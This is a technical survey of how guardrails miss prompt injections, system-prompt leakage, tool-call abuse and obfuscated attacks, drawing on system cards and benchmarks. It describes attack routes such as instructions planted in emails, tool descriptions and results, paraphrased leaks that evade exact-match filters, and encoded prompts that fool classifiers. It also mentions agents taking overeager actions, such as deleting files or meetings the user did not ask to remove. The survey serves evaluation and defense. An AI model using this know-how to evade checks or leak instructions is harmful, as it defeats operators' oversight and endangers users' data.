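An analyst can usually work out what input the guardrail lacked when it missed an injection by comparing the guardrail's input log with the application's records.

| What the guardrail lacked | How to recognise it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The text would be acceptable if the user had asked for that action | The conversation |
| The author | The text would be acceptable from the user or a trusted colleague | Email headers, web addresses, file ownership |
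| The boundaries of the document | The text passes for a new message or a system notice | The application's record of what it inserted |
| Part of the text | The model received words that the guardrail did not | The raw page or file |

Some misses won't fit any row. Suppose an email contains an explicit instruction for the assistant to abandon its instructions, and the guardrail receives the whole email but doesn't flag it. The guardrail had enough text to recognise the attack and failed to do so. More training examples may fix that, as they may for a missed jailbreak.

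If the guardrail accepts a question as well as a document, the analyst can retest the missed document with the question included. The analyst also needs to test harmless documents this way, because Rai's results suggest that a badly matched question adds false alarms.

### What developers' system cards measure

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Recent cards give low figures for prompt injection. Most of these figures measure how often an attack succeeded against the model, with or without guardrails around it, but readers can mistake them for guardrail miss rates.

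Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 separates the two most clearly. Anthropic uses probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In some products it adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls and calls the combination "auto mode". The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking.

| Test | Guardrail added | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with guardrail | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with guardrail |
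|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | 0.56% | 0.18% | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.54% | 0.25% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Browser | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% | 31.5% | 0.08% |

The coding test had 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 in all. At those rates, about 45 attacks succeeded on Opus 5 without the probes and 14 with them. If the two runs were otherwise alike, the probes missed roughly a third of the attacks that would have worked. For Opus 4.8, they missed a similar proportion in coding but over 70% in computer use. For Mythos 5, the probes made almost no difference in coding, where attacks succeeded 0.45% of the time without them and 0.41% with them. The proportions missed are rough estimates from small counts. Anthropic's injection tables give no false-positive rates.

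Without a guardrail, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut successful coding attacks by 92%. An operator who switches models could see a similar drop even if the guardrail misses as many attacks as before.

The attackers in these tests had many attempts and had refined their methods on earlier models or on the test scenarios themselves. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

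OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less clear about which guardrails were running. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, but OpenAI doesn't state whether its production guardrails were on. A second test, with the security company Gray Swan, used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, which suggests the test measured the model and guardrails together. Attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

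Anthropic reports a similar test, in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because Anthropic switched off its extra guardrails and used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from a longer period. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

The choice of attacks can even reverse a ranking of models. In OpenAI's tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In the Gray Swan test that Anthropic reports, Luna was the weakest of the three at 43.9%, followed by Terra at 30.4%.

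Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. In Anthropic's version of the test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.969¹⁵ = 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%, probably because attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios and repeatedly succeeded in others. An operator therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker using only the average success rate of a single attempt.

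Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The improvement hasn't reached every model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan results ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, again within 15 attacks. If a guardrail misses an injection, the attack will often still fail against Gemini, but an operator running the Nemotron model has little protection left.

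## Prompt leakage

Prompt leakage happens when a user gets a model to reveal its system prompt or a secret stored in it. The system prompt, which users normally don't see, is a set of instructions that an application's operator gives the model before the user's first message. It may set the assistant's role and tone, list topics to avoid, and explain when to use each tool.

A guardrail can check for prompt leakage in both the user's input and the model's reply. It can miss the attempt if the user's question looks ordinary, and it can miss the leak if the reply paraphrases the instructions.

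### What a leak gives away

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator put in it. An attacker can use a leaked database password outside the chat, but gains nothing from an instruction to be polite. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* lists credentials, internal limits, filtering rules and user permissions among the things that operators put in system prompts but shouldn't.

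OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who learns the limit gains very little if the bank's payment software enforces it, but if only the model does, the customer now knows which rule to persuade the model to ignore. In another OWASP example, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids external links and code execution, then writes an injection to get around those rules.

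OWASP says operators shouldn't treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends keeping passwords in systems the model can't access directly and having ordinary software check permissions. OWASP also argues that hiding the prompt's wording achieves less than operators may expect, because users can work out many of the rules by testing different requests and watching the replies. For example, a customer who asks a shop's assistant for refunds of different sizes may discover the refund limit even if the assistant never states it.

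Other researchers treat parts of the prompt as worth protecting. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, point out that prompts can contain proprietary instructions. An operator can move a password out of the prompt, but the model still needs its instructions, including any that a competitor would like to copy. A leakage guardrail is useful for protecting those instructions, but it is a poor reason to leave a password in the prompt.

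The written policy should list which parts of the prompt are protected. Otherwise, one reviewer may count a reply that mentions the assistant's role as a leak, while another considers it a normal introduction.

### Questions that look ordinary

People often ask an assistant what it can do, what rules it follows, or why it refused a request. A question about the assistant's guidelines could come from a confused customer or from a competitor collecting its instructions, and a guardrail can't distinguish between them. Nayan and colleagues note that such a question isn't inherently malicious, and that a follow-up asking for the exact wording can look like an innocent request for clarification.

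The guardrail also classifies the question before the model replies, and the same question might produce a one-line description of the service or the whole system prompt. AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, reads only the user's messages, so they describe it as detecting behaviour associated with extraction rather than leaks themselves. An operator could block every question about the assistant's instructions, but that would also block many customers with a legitimate reason to ask.

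Blunter attempts are easier to recognise. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested guardrails on 250 short prompts, half of them harmless. The other 125 were attacks from Tensor Trust, a public collection gathered through an online game. Of these, 65 were attempts to extract a secret and 60 were attempts to hijack the model's instructions.

Delaunay tested five open decision models. Like TypeSafe's Jev, these return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. He compared them with Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model from Google, which he used in two ways. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. All the models used a threshold of 0.5. The last column gives a rough 95% interval calculated from the counts, which is the range of true recall rates that fit each result reasonably well.

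| Model | Extraction attempts missed, of 65 | Recall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 56 | 13.8% | 7–24% |
| Tev1-4B | 13 | 80.0% | 69–88% |
| Nimble-9B | 12 | 81.5% | 70–89% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 11 | 83.1% | 72–90% |
| Clef-27B | 1 | 98.5% | 92–100% |
| Gemma4-8B, scored on its first token | 27 | 58.5% | 46–70% |
| Gemma4-8B, writing out a verdict | 29 | 55.4% | 43–67% |

The sample is large enough to conclude that Tev1-0.8B misses most of these attacks and that Clef-27B does better than the other models, but it is too small to rank Tev1-4B, Nimble-9B and Clef-Flash-9B, which differ by one or two prompts. Although Clef-27B missed only one prompt, its true miss rate on similar prompts could be as high as 8%.

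Many of the misses were due to the threshold. Tev1-4B had an AUROC of 0.996 on all 125 attacks, so it almost always scored an attack higher than a harmless prompt. Yet it caught only 70% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of them with few extra false alarms on this set.

Only Tev1-0.8B raised a false alarm, on one of 50 hard benign prompts containing words such as "password" and "system prompt". With only 50 prompts, a model that raised none could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Delaunay describes the prompts as educational, security and programming questions. A customer asking an assistant about its own rules could be harder to tell apart from an attacker.

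Tensor Trust is public, so some of the models may have trained on it. Delaunay didn't control for this, whereas Fomin held out his password-extraction datasets.

### Replies that reveal without quoting

An output filter has more information because it can compare the reply with the system prompt. Suppose a broadband company's prompt includes this rule: "If a customer threatens to cancel, offer three months at half price." The company wants the assistant to follow the rule without telling customers how it works.

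An exact-match filter blocks any reply that shares at least eight consecutive words with the prompt. A meaning-based filter is a language model that reads the prompt and the reply and judges whether the reply reveals the rule.

| Reply | Exact-match filter | Meaning-based filter | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My instructions are: if a customer threatens to cancel, offer three months at half price." | Blocks | Blocks | Block |
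| "People who say they're leaving usually get 50% off for a quarter of a year." | Passes | Should block | Block |
| "Before you go, would you like three months at half price?" | Passes | May block | Pass |

The exact-match filter misses the reply about people who are leaving, although a customer could use that reply as easily as the original wording. Making the filter stricter, for example by requiring only five matching words, wouldn't catch the reply, because it shares only the word "a" with the rule. The stricter filter would also start blocking the offer that the company wants the assistant to make.

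That offer is also hard for the meaning-based filter to classify, because it mentions the discount. To classify it as harmless, the filter needs access to the conversation, in which the customer has just threatened to cancel.

The conversation also matters when the user supplies the protected text. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), Feng and Stiller point out that a check that reads only the output can't determine where the output's content came from. If a customer finds the rule on a forum and asks the assistant to translate it into French, the translation conveys the rule but reveals nothing the customer didn't already have.

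### How many leaks each filter misses

Most measurements concern private data passing through systems of agents, so they are only a rough guide to system prompts. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) describes 200 labelled samples from agent pipelines, of which 100 contained a leak. Exact matching found 88 of the leaks, including every complete one, and the 12 it missed were all partial. Models may often quote word for word when they reveal everything, which would make exact matching more useful than the broadband example suggests. Attackers who know about the filter could still ask for a paraphrase.

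Meaning-based checks can have high recall after calibration. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) adds one to its exact-match detector to find paraphrases and replies that disclose only the kind of information involved. In one test, the added check caught 97.8% of leaks from one model and 94.9% from another, and more than 97% of its flags were correct. The paper still doesn't treat either detector as ground truth.

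*AgentLeak* (2026) reports that its meaning-based check missed 7.4% of leaks, with a false-positive rate below 5%. Both figures are for English text only. When leaks are rare, most of the replies the check blocks could be harmless even at that false-positive rate.

### AUDITPLAN and paraphrased leaks

In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained models to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan identifies any threat and commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting. This method changes the main model rather than adding a separate guardrail, but the researchers score leaks with a three-stage check that resembles an output filter.

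The check first looks for a canary, a made-up string planted in the hidden text. If the canary appears in a reply, that is strong evidence of a leak. The check then searches for phrases typical of disclosure, such as "my system prompt". Finally, a language model rates the reply from 0 to 10 for leakage that the earlier stages can't detect. The canary search misses paraphrased leaks, and the phrase search can flag a polite refusal to share "my system prompt".

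On 300 prompts designed to cause leakage, a model with three billion parameters leaked protected content 5.3% of the time before training. After training with the full method, it leaked 0.36% of the time on average over three runs, or on about one prompt in 300. Jampani and colleagues list paraphrased leakage and the confusion of leakage attempts with jailbreaks as the two most challenging kinds of failure that remain. In a paraphrased leak, the answer omits the canary but reveals the structure or intent of the hidden prompt.

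The error analysis doesn't count the failures of each kind, so it doesn't show how much harder paraphrases are to detect. A separate test that included paraphrased leakage gave a higher leakage rate of 0.9%. That test had only 180 prompts, including jailbreaks and harmless requests, so the rate represents at most two leaks.

The paper's case studies don't show how often leaks get past an exact-match check either, because the researchers constructed them to illustrate recurring failures, not to reproduce particular test items. They do show how it can happen. In one, a user asks about a fictional assistant's secret instructions, and the model's speculation paraphrases its own instructions, which an exact-match check can miss.

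The true leakage rate could also be higher than 0.36%. Jampani and colleagues used the same judge prompt and thresholds for training and testing. If the judge misses a kind of paraphrase, training doesn't penalise it and the test doesn't count it. Agreement between a second review of 150 items and the original judge was 0.86, and the researchers say human auditing is still needed.

### Finding leakage misses with invented secrets

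An evaluator can test for leakage without risking real credentials by putting invented rules and a canary in a copy of the system prompt. The log should record the user's message, the input check's verdict, the reply and the output check's verdict.

| What happened | What to record |
|---|---|
| The input check passed an attempt, and the model revealed nothing | A miss on input, with no leak |
| The input check passed an attempt, and the output check blocked the leak | A miss on input that the output check made up for |
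| Both checks passed, and the reply quoted the prompt | A miss on both, with a possible fault in the exact-match filter |
| Both checks passed, and the reply conveyed a protected rule in other words | A miss on both, which calls for a meaning-based check |

Quoted and paraphrased leaks need separate recall figures, since a filter can catch nearly all of one kind and none of the other. *The Model's Tell* (2026) likewise uses separate tests for exact and semantic leakage of system prompts.

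If the model reveals nothing, the evaluator may have tried too few prompts. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in models and recorded the responses to 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt produced a leak. They calculated that an evaluator who tried 256 of the prompts at random would find no leak in about 41% of those cases.

A model that seldom leaks also gives the evaluator few leaked replies to test the output filter with. The evaluator can instead write a hundred replies that quote the invented rules, a hundred that paraphrase them and a hundred that apply them as intended, and run the filter on all three sets.

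## Tool abuse

In tool abuse, an attacker gets the model to make a harmful tool call. The attacker may be the user, or may plant an instruction in material the model reads. A guardrail trained on conversation checks for harmful or manipulative language, but a harmful call may contain only names, dates and numbers. To recognise the harm, the guardrail needs information about what the user asked for, what the tool does and what the operator permits.

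### What a tool call contains

An application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value, called an argument, for each parameter. It usually writes these in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. The application then runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. The step-by-step record of a whole task is called a trajectory.

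Suppose a user asks an assistant to book half an hour with Priya on Tuesday at 10 to go over the budget.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Tool name | create_event |
| Description | Adds an event to the calendar and emails an invitation to each attendee |
| Arguments | Title: Budget review. Start: Tuesday 10:00. Minutes: 30. Attendees: Priya |
| Result | Event created, one invitation sent |

This call is harmless, but changing one argument could make it harmful. If the attendees are "Priya, D. Marsh" and D. Marsh is a stranger, the tool invites an outsider to a private meeting. Both names look ordinary, so a guardrail needs the user's request, which mentions only Priya, to detect the problem.

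The harm can also start in the tool's description. The company that supplies the calendar tool could add a line telling models to copy every invitation to an outside address. Applications often load descriptions before the conversation begins, so a guardrail that reads only messages and tool results never receives that line.

In other cases, every argument is valid but the call doesn't match the request. If the user asks "Am I free on Tuesday at 10?" and the model deletes the meeting in that slot, the call looks the same as a deletion the user asked for.

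Some tool calls are wrong only because of what happened earlier. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes rule-based checks on tool calls, gives the examples of cancelling a flight that has already departed and cancelling one before looking up its details. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across an interaction. *ToolSafe* (2026) says that guardrails built for content moderation struggle with tool calls because they judge fixed pieces of text.

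Many applications don't check the model's tool calls at all. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports that most current agent systems pass these calls to execution without a control point that works across frameworks. Logging the calls helps with a later investigation, but it can't stop a call, such as a payment, from going through.

### How TraceSafe-Bench creates harmful steps

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on tool calls with TraceSafe-Bench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 trajectories. To build it, the researchers had five language models carry out tasks from a public test of tool use, kept only the runs that executed perfectly, and edited those runs to make them harmful.

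The first stage of editing checks whether a kind of harm would make sense at a given step. For example, a leaked password is a clear violation only if the tool has no use for one. In the second stage, a program makes the change, sometimes with wording from a language model, and deletes everything after the edited step. The guardrail therefore receives a run that is natural until the step where it should intervene, and the researchers know exactly which step is wrong.

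They sampled 90 trajectories for each of 12 risk types.

| Group | Risk types |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An instruction planted in a tool's description, or in a tool's result |
| Privacy leakage | Personal data, an API key (a password for software) or internal system data passed to a tool that doesn't need it |
| Hallucination | An argument with a missing unit, a tool that doesn't exist, an invented value, an extra argument nobody requested, or a parameter whose data type is missing |
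| Interface inconsistencies | An outdated version of a tool, or a description that contradicts the tool's name or parameters |

Only the first group always involves an attacker. Most of the others could be ordinary malfunctions, which an operator may want to stop but wouldn't count as missed attacks.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general language models prompted to act as guardrails and seven specialised guardrails. The table shows the share of trajectories that each of five of these models flagged when it received the list of risks and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

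| Guardrail | Planted in description | Planted in result | API key leak | Invented value | Mean of all 12 | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 93% | 100% | 18% | 70% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 92% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 88% | 100% | 100% | 72% | 92% | 90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 20% | 85% | 37% | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 4% | 82% | 0% | 18% | 4% |

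The "mean" column averages the 12 published rates, because Chen and colleagues' own averages don't match them (for Llama Guard they give 23%).

The first three are general models and flagged so many harmless runs that their high recall is of little use. Qwen3-14B flagged almost the same share of harmless runs as harmful ones. The two specialised guardrails let through most runs, both harmful and harmless. All except Llama Guard were clearly worse at detecting an instruction in a tool's description than in a tool's result.

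Asking a more specific question helped some models. When asked to choose between "benign" and the four risk groups, Qwen3-14B classified 83% of harmful runs correctly and flagged 16% of harmless ones. But gpt-oss-120b got worse, classifying 54% of harmful runs correctly and flagging 59% of harmless ones. An operator would therefore need to test this change on the model they plan to use.

Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. Chen and colleagues print two trajectories that GPT-5 mini wrongly passed, according to the benchmark. In one, they removed the file name from the user's request, so the agent appears to have invented a name for a new document. Few operators would call that harmful. In the other, they marked one parameter of a file-reading tool as outdated. The agent's call didn't use that parameter, so GPT-5 mini's verdict of "safe" looks correct. A security firm helped audit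 ten trajectories of each type, but anyone using the benchmark to collect misses should still read each miss.

### Does skill with structured data explain the results?

Chen and colleagues compared scores on TraceSafe-Bench with scores on other tests. The strongest correlation, 0.79 (0.80 in the body of the paper), was with a test of detecting errors in text written from structured data such as JSON. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was only 0.05. They conclude that skill with structured data is the main bottleneck, because a model has to parse a trajectory before judging whether it is dangerous.

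Twenty systems is a small sample for a correlation, and the paper doesn't state how many of them it used. The coding scores came from public leaderboards of general models, so that comparison may cover only the 13 general ones. The Fisher transformation, a standard method, gives rough 95% ranges for 20 systems and for 13. It converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of systems, and converts the results back.

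| TraceSafe-Bench score compared with | Correlation | Range with 20 systems | Range with 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection in text from structured data | 0.79 | 0.53 to 0.91 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.84 | 0.12 to 0.88 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 0.05 | −0.40 to 0.48 | −0.52 to 0.58 |

The link with structured data is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for jailbreak resistance is too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because ten of the 13 general models come from three developers, and models from one developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

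Even a precise correlation wouldn't establish the cause. Better training could improve both a model's handling of JSON and its judgement of tool calls without one causing the other. The structured-data test is also a detection task, in which a model checks text against facts, so it may correlate with TraceSafe-Bench because both require careful checking. The jailbreak test measures whether a model resists jailbreaks, which is a different skill from recognising a harmful call.

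Another problem is that Chen and colleagues used F1 for the correlations. If they computed it on harmful and harmless runs together, and the harmless group also had 90 runs, a guardrail that flagged every run would score 0.96. The correlation might then partly reflect a tendency to flag everything.

Llama Guard's results also suggest that guardrails miss tool abuse for reasons besides parsing. It caught every leak of users' personal data but only 4% of the instructions planted in tool results, although both were in the same format. Its policy covers privacy, so a gap in the policy explains the missed injections better than a parsing problem does.

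Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* provides some better evidence that format matters, because it compares each injection detector's results on emails and tables from the BIPIA benchmark. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails and 2% of those in tables, and Protect AI's v2 fell from 58% to 4%. But Pangolin improved from 67% to 77%, and PIGuard caught at least 94% of both. The emails and tables may also differ in length and other ways, so format might not explain the whole drop.

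An evaluator could test whether the JSON format causes misses by running one guardrail on the original trajectories and on the same trajectories rewritten as plain sentences, with every fact unchanged. If recall is higher on the rewritten version without more false alarms, the format was causing misses. If it isn't, training the guardrail to read JSON probably won't help.

### The twelve attacks that DriftNet missed

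A detector can also read a whole trajectory and look for the point where the agent stops working for the user. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small model to do this on 9,081 synthetic trajectories. For each step, the model reads the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result, along with features showing whether the arguments contain an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and domains. It decides whether an attack succeeded and labels the step where the attacker's instruction entered and the steps that served the attacker.

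In one training example, a tool that looks up loan fees returns a planted "policy" about sending customer information to an outside address. The agent's tool-call arguments still contain nothing suspicious at that step. The features for external recipients change when the agent then adds the outside address as a beneficiary.

On 1,722 test trajectories, DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947. It flagged none of the 218 trajectories in which the agent had resisted an attack. A simpler detector, which counted features such as suspicious keywords and external recipients, caught 90% of attacks in which every later step served the attacker. It caught 11% of those in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then recovered, compared with 99% for DriftNet, and 17% of those in which the agent obeyed after a delay, compared with 93% for DriftNet.

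Pinjari and Saint-Germain list all 12 misses with DriftNet's estimate of the probability of an attack. The threshold was 0.5.

| Setting | How the agent obeyed | Attacker's goal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | After a delay | Data theft | 0.430 |
| Banking | After a delay | Direct harm | 0.110 |
| Coding | After a delay | Spreading over several steps | 0.055 |
| Email | After a delay | Data theft | 0.007 |
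| Email | After a delay | Changing parameters | 0.004 |
| Banking | After a delay | Direct harm | 0.002 |
| Banking | Briefly | Corrupting the agent's reasoning | 0.001 |
| Banking | After a delay | Direct harm | 0.001 |
| Coding | Briefly | Spreading over several steps | 0.001 |
| Coding | Throughout | Spreading over several steps | 0.000 |
| Coding | Briefly | Spreading over several steps | 0.000 |
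| Coding | After a delay | Changing parameters | 0.000 |

In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point looked like a routine tool result and contained no readable instruction. Any written trace of the attack appeared only in a later step, so a guardrail that read only the labelled result would have had nothing to detect.

This evidence is weaker because the trajectories are synthetic. A real injection has to reach the model, but the language model that wrote this data could label a step as an attack without including the instruction. Pinjari and Saint-Germain partly blame such labelling errors for the misses. Removing all nine cases would reduce DriftNet's misses from 12 of 775 attacks (1.5%) to 3 of 766 (0.4%). The researchers read only the errors, so they don't know how many of the 763 attacks that DriftNet caught also had an empty injection step.

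In 11 of the 12 misses, the agent took an internal action, such as freezing a card, moving an email to a folder, running a test or fetching a list of beneficiaries. None of these involved an outside address, so the features for external recipients didn't change, and checking where data goes would not have caught them. Whether freezing a card is harmful depends on whether the user asked for it, so a guardrail has to check the action against the user's request.

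A guardrail should therefore check actions as well as text, and compare those actions with the request. Hashmi and colleagues also found that later stages of email attacks were easier to predict, but DriftNet's misses show that later evidence can still be faint.

DriftNet's high recall may not carry over to real agents, because all the data came from one generator and the synthetic users' names and companies revealed many of the labels. Knowing only which invented world a trajectory belonged to was enough to classify 86.9% of trajectories correctly. DriftNet was tested on completed logs, so an operator could use it to find and undo damage but not to stop a transfer.

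### Comparing each call with the user's goal

OpenAI's tool check compares each tool call with the user's goal before the call runs, then does the same with the result. If a user asks about the weather and the tool returns the temperature and the user's bank balance, the second check flags the balance as unrelated private data. The check is meant to pass any reasonable action that serves the user's goal, even if it does so poorly.

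OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action or result. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, it caught 98.6% of these at a 1% false-positive rate. With GPT-4.1 nano, it caught none at that rate, although its AUROC was 0.943. Some harmless conversations probably scored as high as the attacks, so no threshold could separate them.

In the published example of a misaligned call, the user asks to schedule a meeting with Priya and the agent also requests a list of bank accounts, which is an obvious mismatch. A stranger added to the attendees would be harder to catch because the user did ask for the event. The check receives the call's arguments and could flag the extra name, but the published results don't separate wrong tools from wrong arguments. A later version of OpenAI's documentation adds 1,046 samples generated with AgentDojo, a benchmark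 of injection attacks on agents.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and the check runs twice on each, the task involves 40 checks. At a 1% false-positive rate, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. GPT-4.1 mini typically takes about 1.5 seconds per check, so 40 checks add about a minute to the task.

Meta documents a similar check, *AlignmentCheck*, which compares an agent's actions with the user's stated objective and examines the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed.

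Anthropic applies the idea in Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode's action classifier checks for dangerous actions the user didn't intend, including cases where the agent goes beyond the user's request without any attack. gu-log (2026) gives these figures from Anthropic's tests.

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
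| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but roughly triples the miss rate. That rate was measured on only 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it doesn't know enough about the user's systems. For example, the same delete command can be routine if the folder is temporary and disastrous if it holds the only copy of the company's records.

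### General judges and fixed rules

Mozilla.ai also tested whether general-purpose judges could assess tool calls without special training. It gave two small open models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, 13,054 calls from the HammerBench collection. The tests covered malfunctions, not attacks, and required the judges to decide whether each call had enough parameters, suited the request and used a tool on the list.

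FlowJudge's recall was 0.04 with instructions alone and 0.52 with three worked examples. GLIDER's was 0.32, and when given examples, it judged them instead of the call. These figures are hard to interpret because the post is unclear about whether they measure detection of faulty or working calls. Faulty calls appear to make up at least three quarters of the data, so flagging at random would give a precision of 0.75 or more. The published precision was 0.44 to 0.63, so either the judges did worse than chance or the figures treat working calls as the ones to find.

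The repeated runs are clearer evidence of unreliability. When FlowJudge assessed the same calls three times, agreement between its verdicts was low, with a kappa of 0.26 to 0.27. It gave one correct call a score of 1, then 2, then 1, and in one explanation it wrote that the tool was on the list and then that there was no list. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that neither model was designed for this task.

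Ordinary software can make some of the same checks more consistently. LEANGUARD rejects a call if it names an unknown tool, omits a required field or acts on something that doesn't belong to the customer. LEANGUARD can also enforce the operator's rules, which a comparison with the user's goal may not cover. Here is how the two approaches should handle four harmful calls.

| Harmful call | Comparison with the user's goal | Fixed rules |
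|---|---|---|
| An invitation includes a stranger | Catches it if the check compares names closely | Catch it if outside guests need approval |
| The agent deletes a meeting when the user asked only if they were free | Catches it | Catch it if deletions need approval |
| A user talks a shop's bot into a refund for an order that never existed | Passes it, because the user wants the refund | Catch it by looking up the order |
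| A coding agent runs a command that destroys files | Catches it if the effect is clear and the user didn't ask for it | Catch it only if they can model the command or block it by default |

The last case is a practical limit on rules. In LEANGUARD's tests on attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped were blocked by default because they used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands. Blocking these calls may suit a customer service bot, but a coding agent needs to run such commands routinely.

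## Obfuscation

An attacker can disguise a message with a code, altered characters or another language. The guardrail still receives the whole message, but the attack works if the guardrail can't interpret it and the main model can.

### Why a change of form matters

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. Llama Guard 3 8B has a list of 128,256 tokens and converts each one into 4,096 numbers (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *DecipherGuard*). A common word such as "calendar" is often a single token, but the misspelling "calander" may be split into two or three, and that sequence will have appeared much less often in the model's training data.

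A detector learns which patterns of tokens tend to appear in attacks. Altered spelling breaks up some of those patterns, and encoding can remove nearly all of them, so the detector may give the attack a low score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, WildGuard blocked nearly all the plain requests but missed most of the encoded ones.

The main model is usually larger than the guardrail and has trained on more text, including misspellings, computer code and many languages. It can also work out the meaning of obfuscated text as it writes its reply, whereas some guardrails must classify the text in one step. If the main model can't interpret the text either, the guardrail's miss probably does no harm.

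An unfamiliar form can also raise the score. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested guardrails on 345 harmful Russian requests, eight altered versions of them, and harmless requests on the same topics. The guardrails included HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small model they built for Russian and English, and YuFeng-XGuard, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Guardrail | Attacks missed, unaltered | Attacks missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, unaltered | Harmless requests flagged, altered |
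|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

After the alterations, Llama Guard 4 missed less than half as many attacks, but the share of harmless requests it flagged more than tripled. It seems to flag strange-looking text regardless of its meaning. Recall on altered attacks can therefore be high even when the model doesn't recognize the attacks, and an evaluator needs to test altered harmless text as well to detect this.

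### Encoded prompts in the TRACE benchmark

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts that covered ten attack strategies. Encoding the prompt with a cipher or similar scheme caused the largest drop in performance.

Their measure was F1, calculated from recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

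This table covers the three model families with the highest scores on prompts, including PolyGuard, a multilingual guardrail. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Guardrail | F1, all prompts | F1, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 0.912 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.884 | 0.435 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.883 | 0.484 |
| WildGuard | 0.864 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.731 | 0.550 |
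| Flagging every prompt | about 0.73 | about 0.47 |

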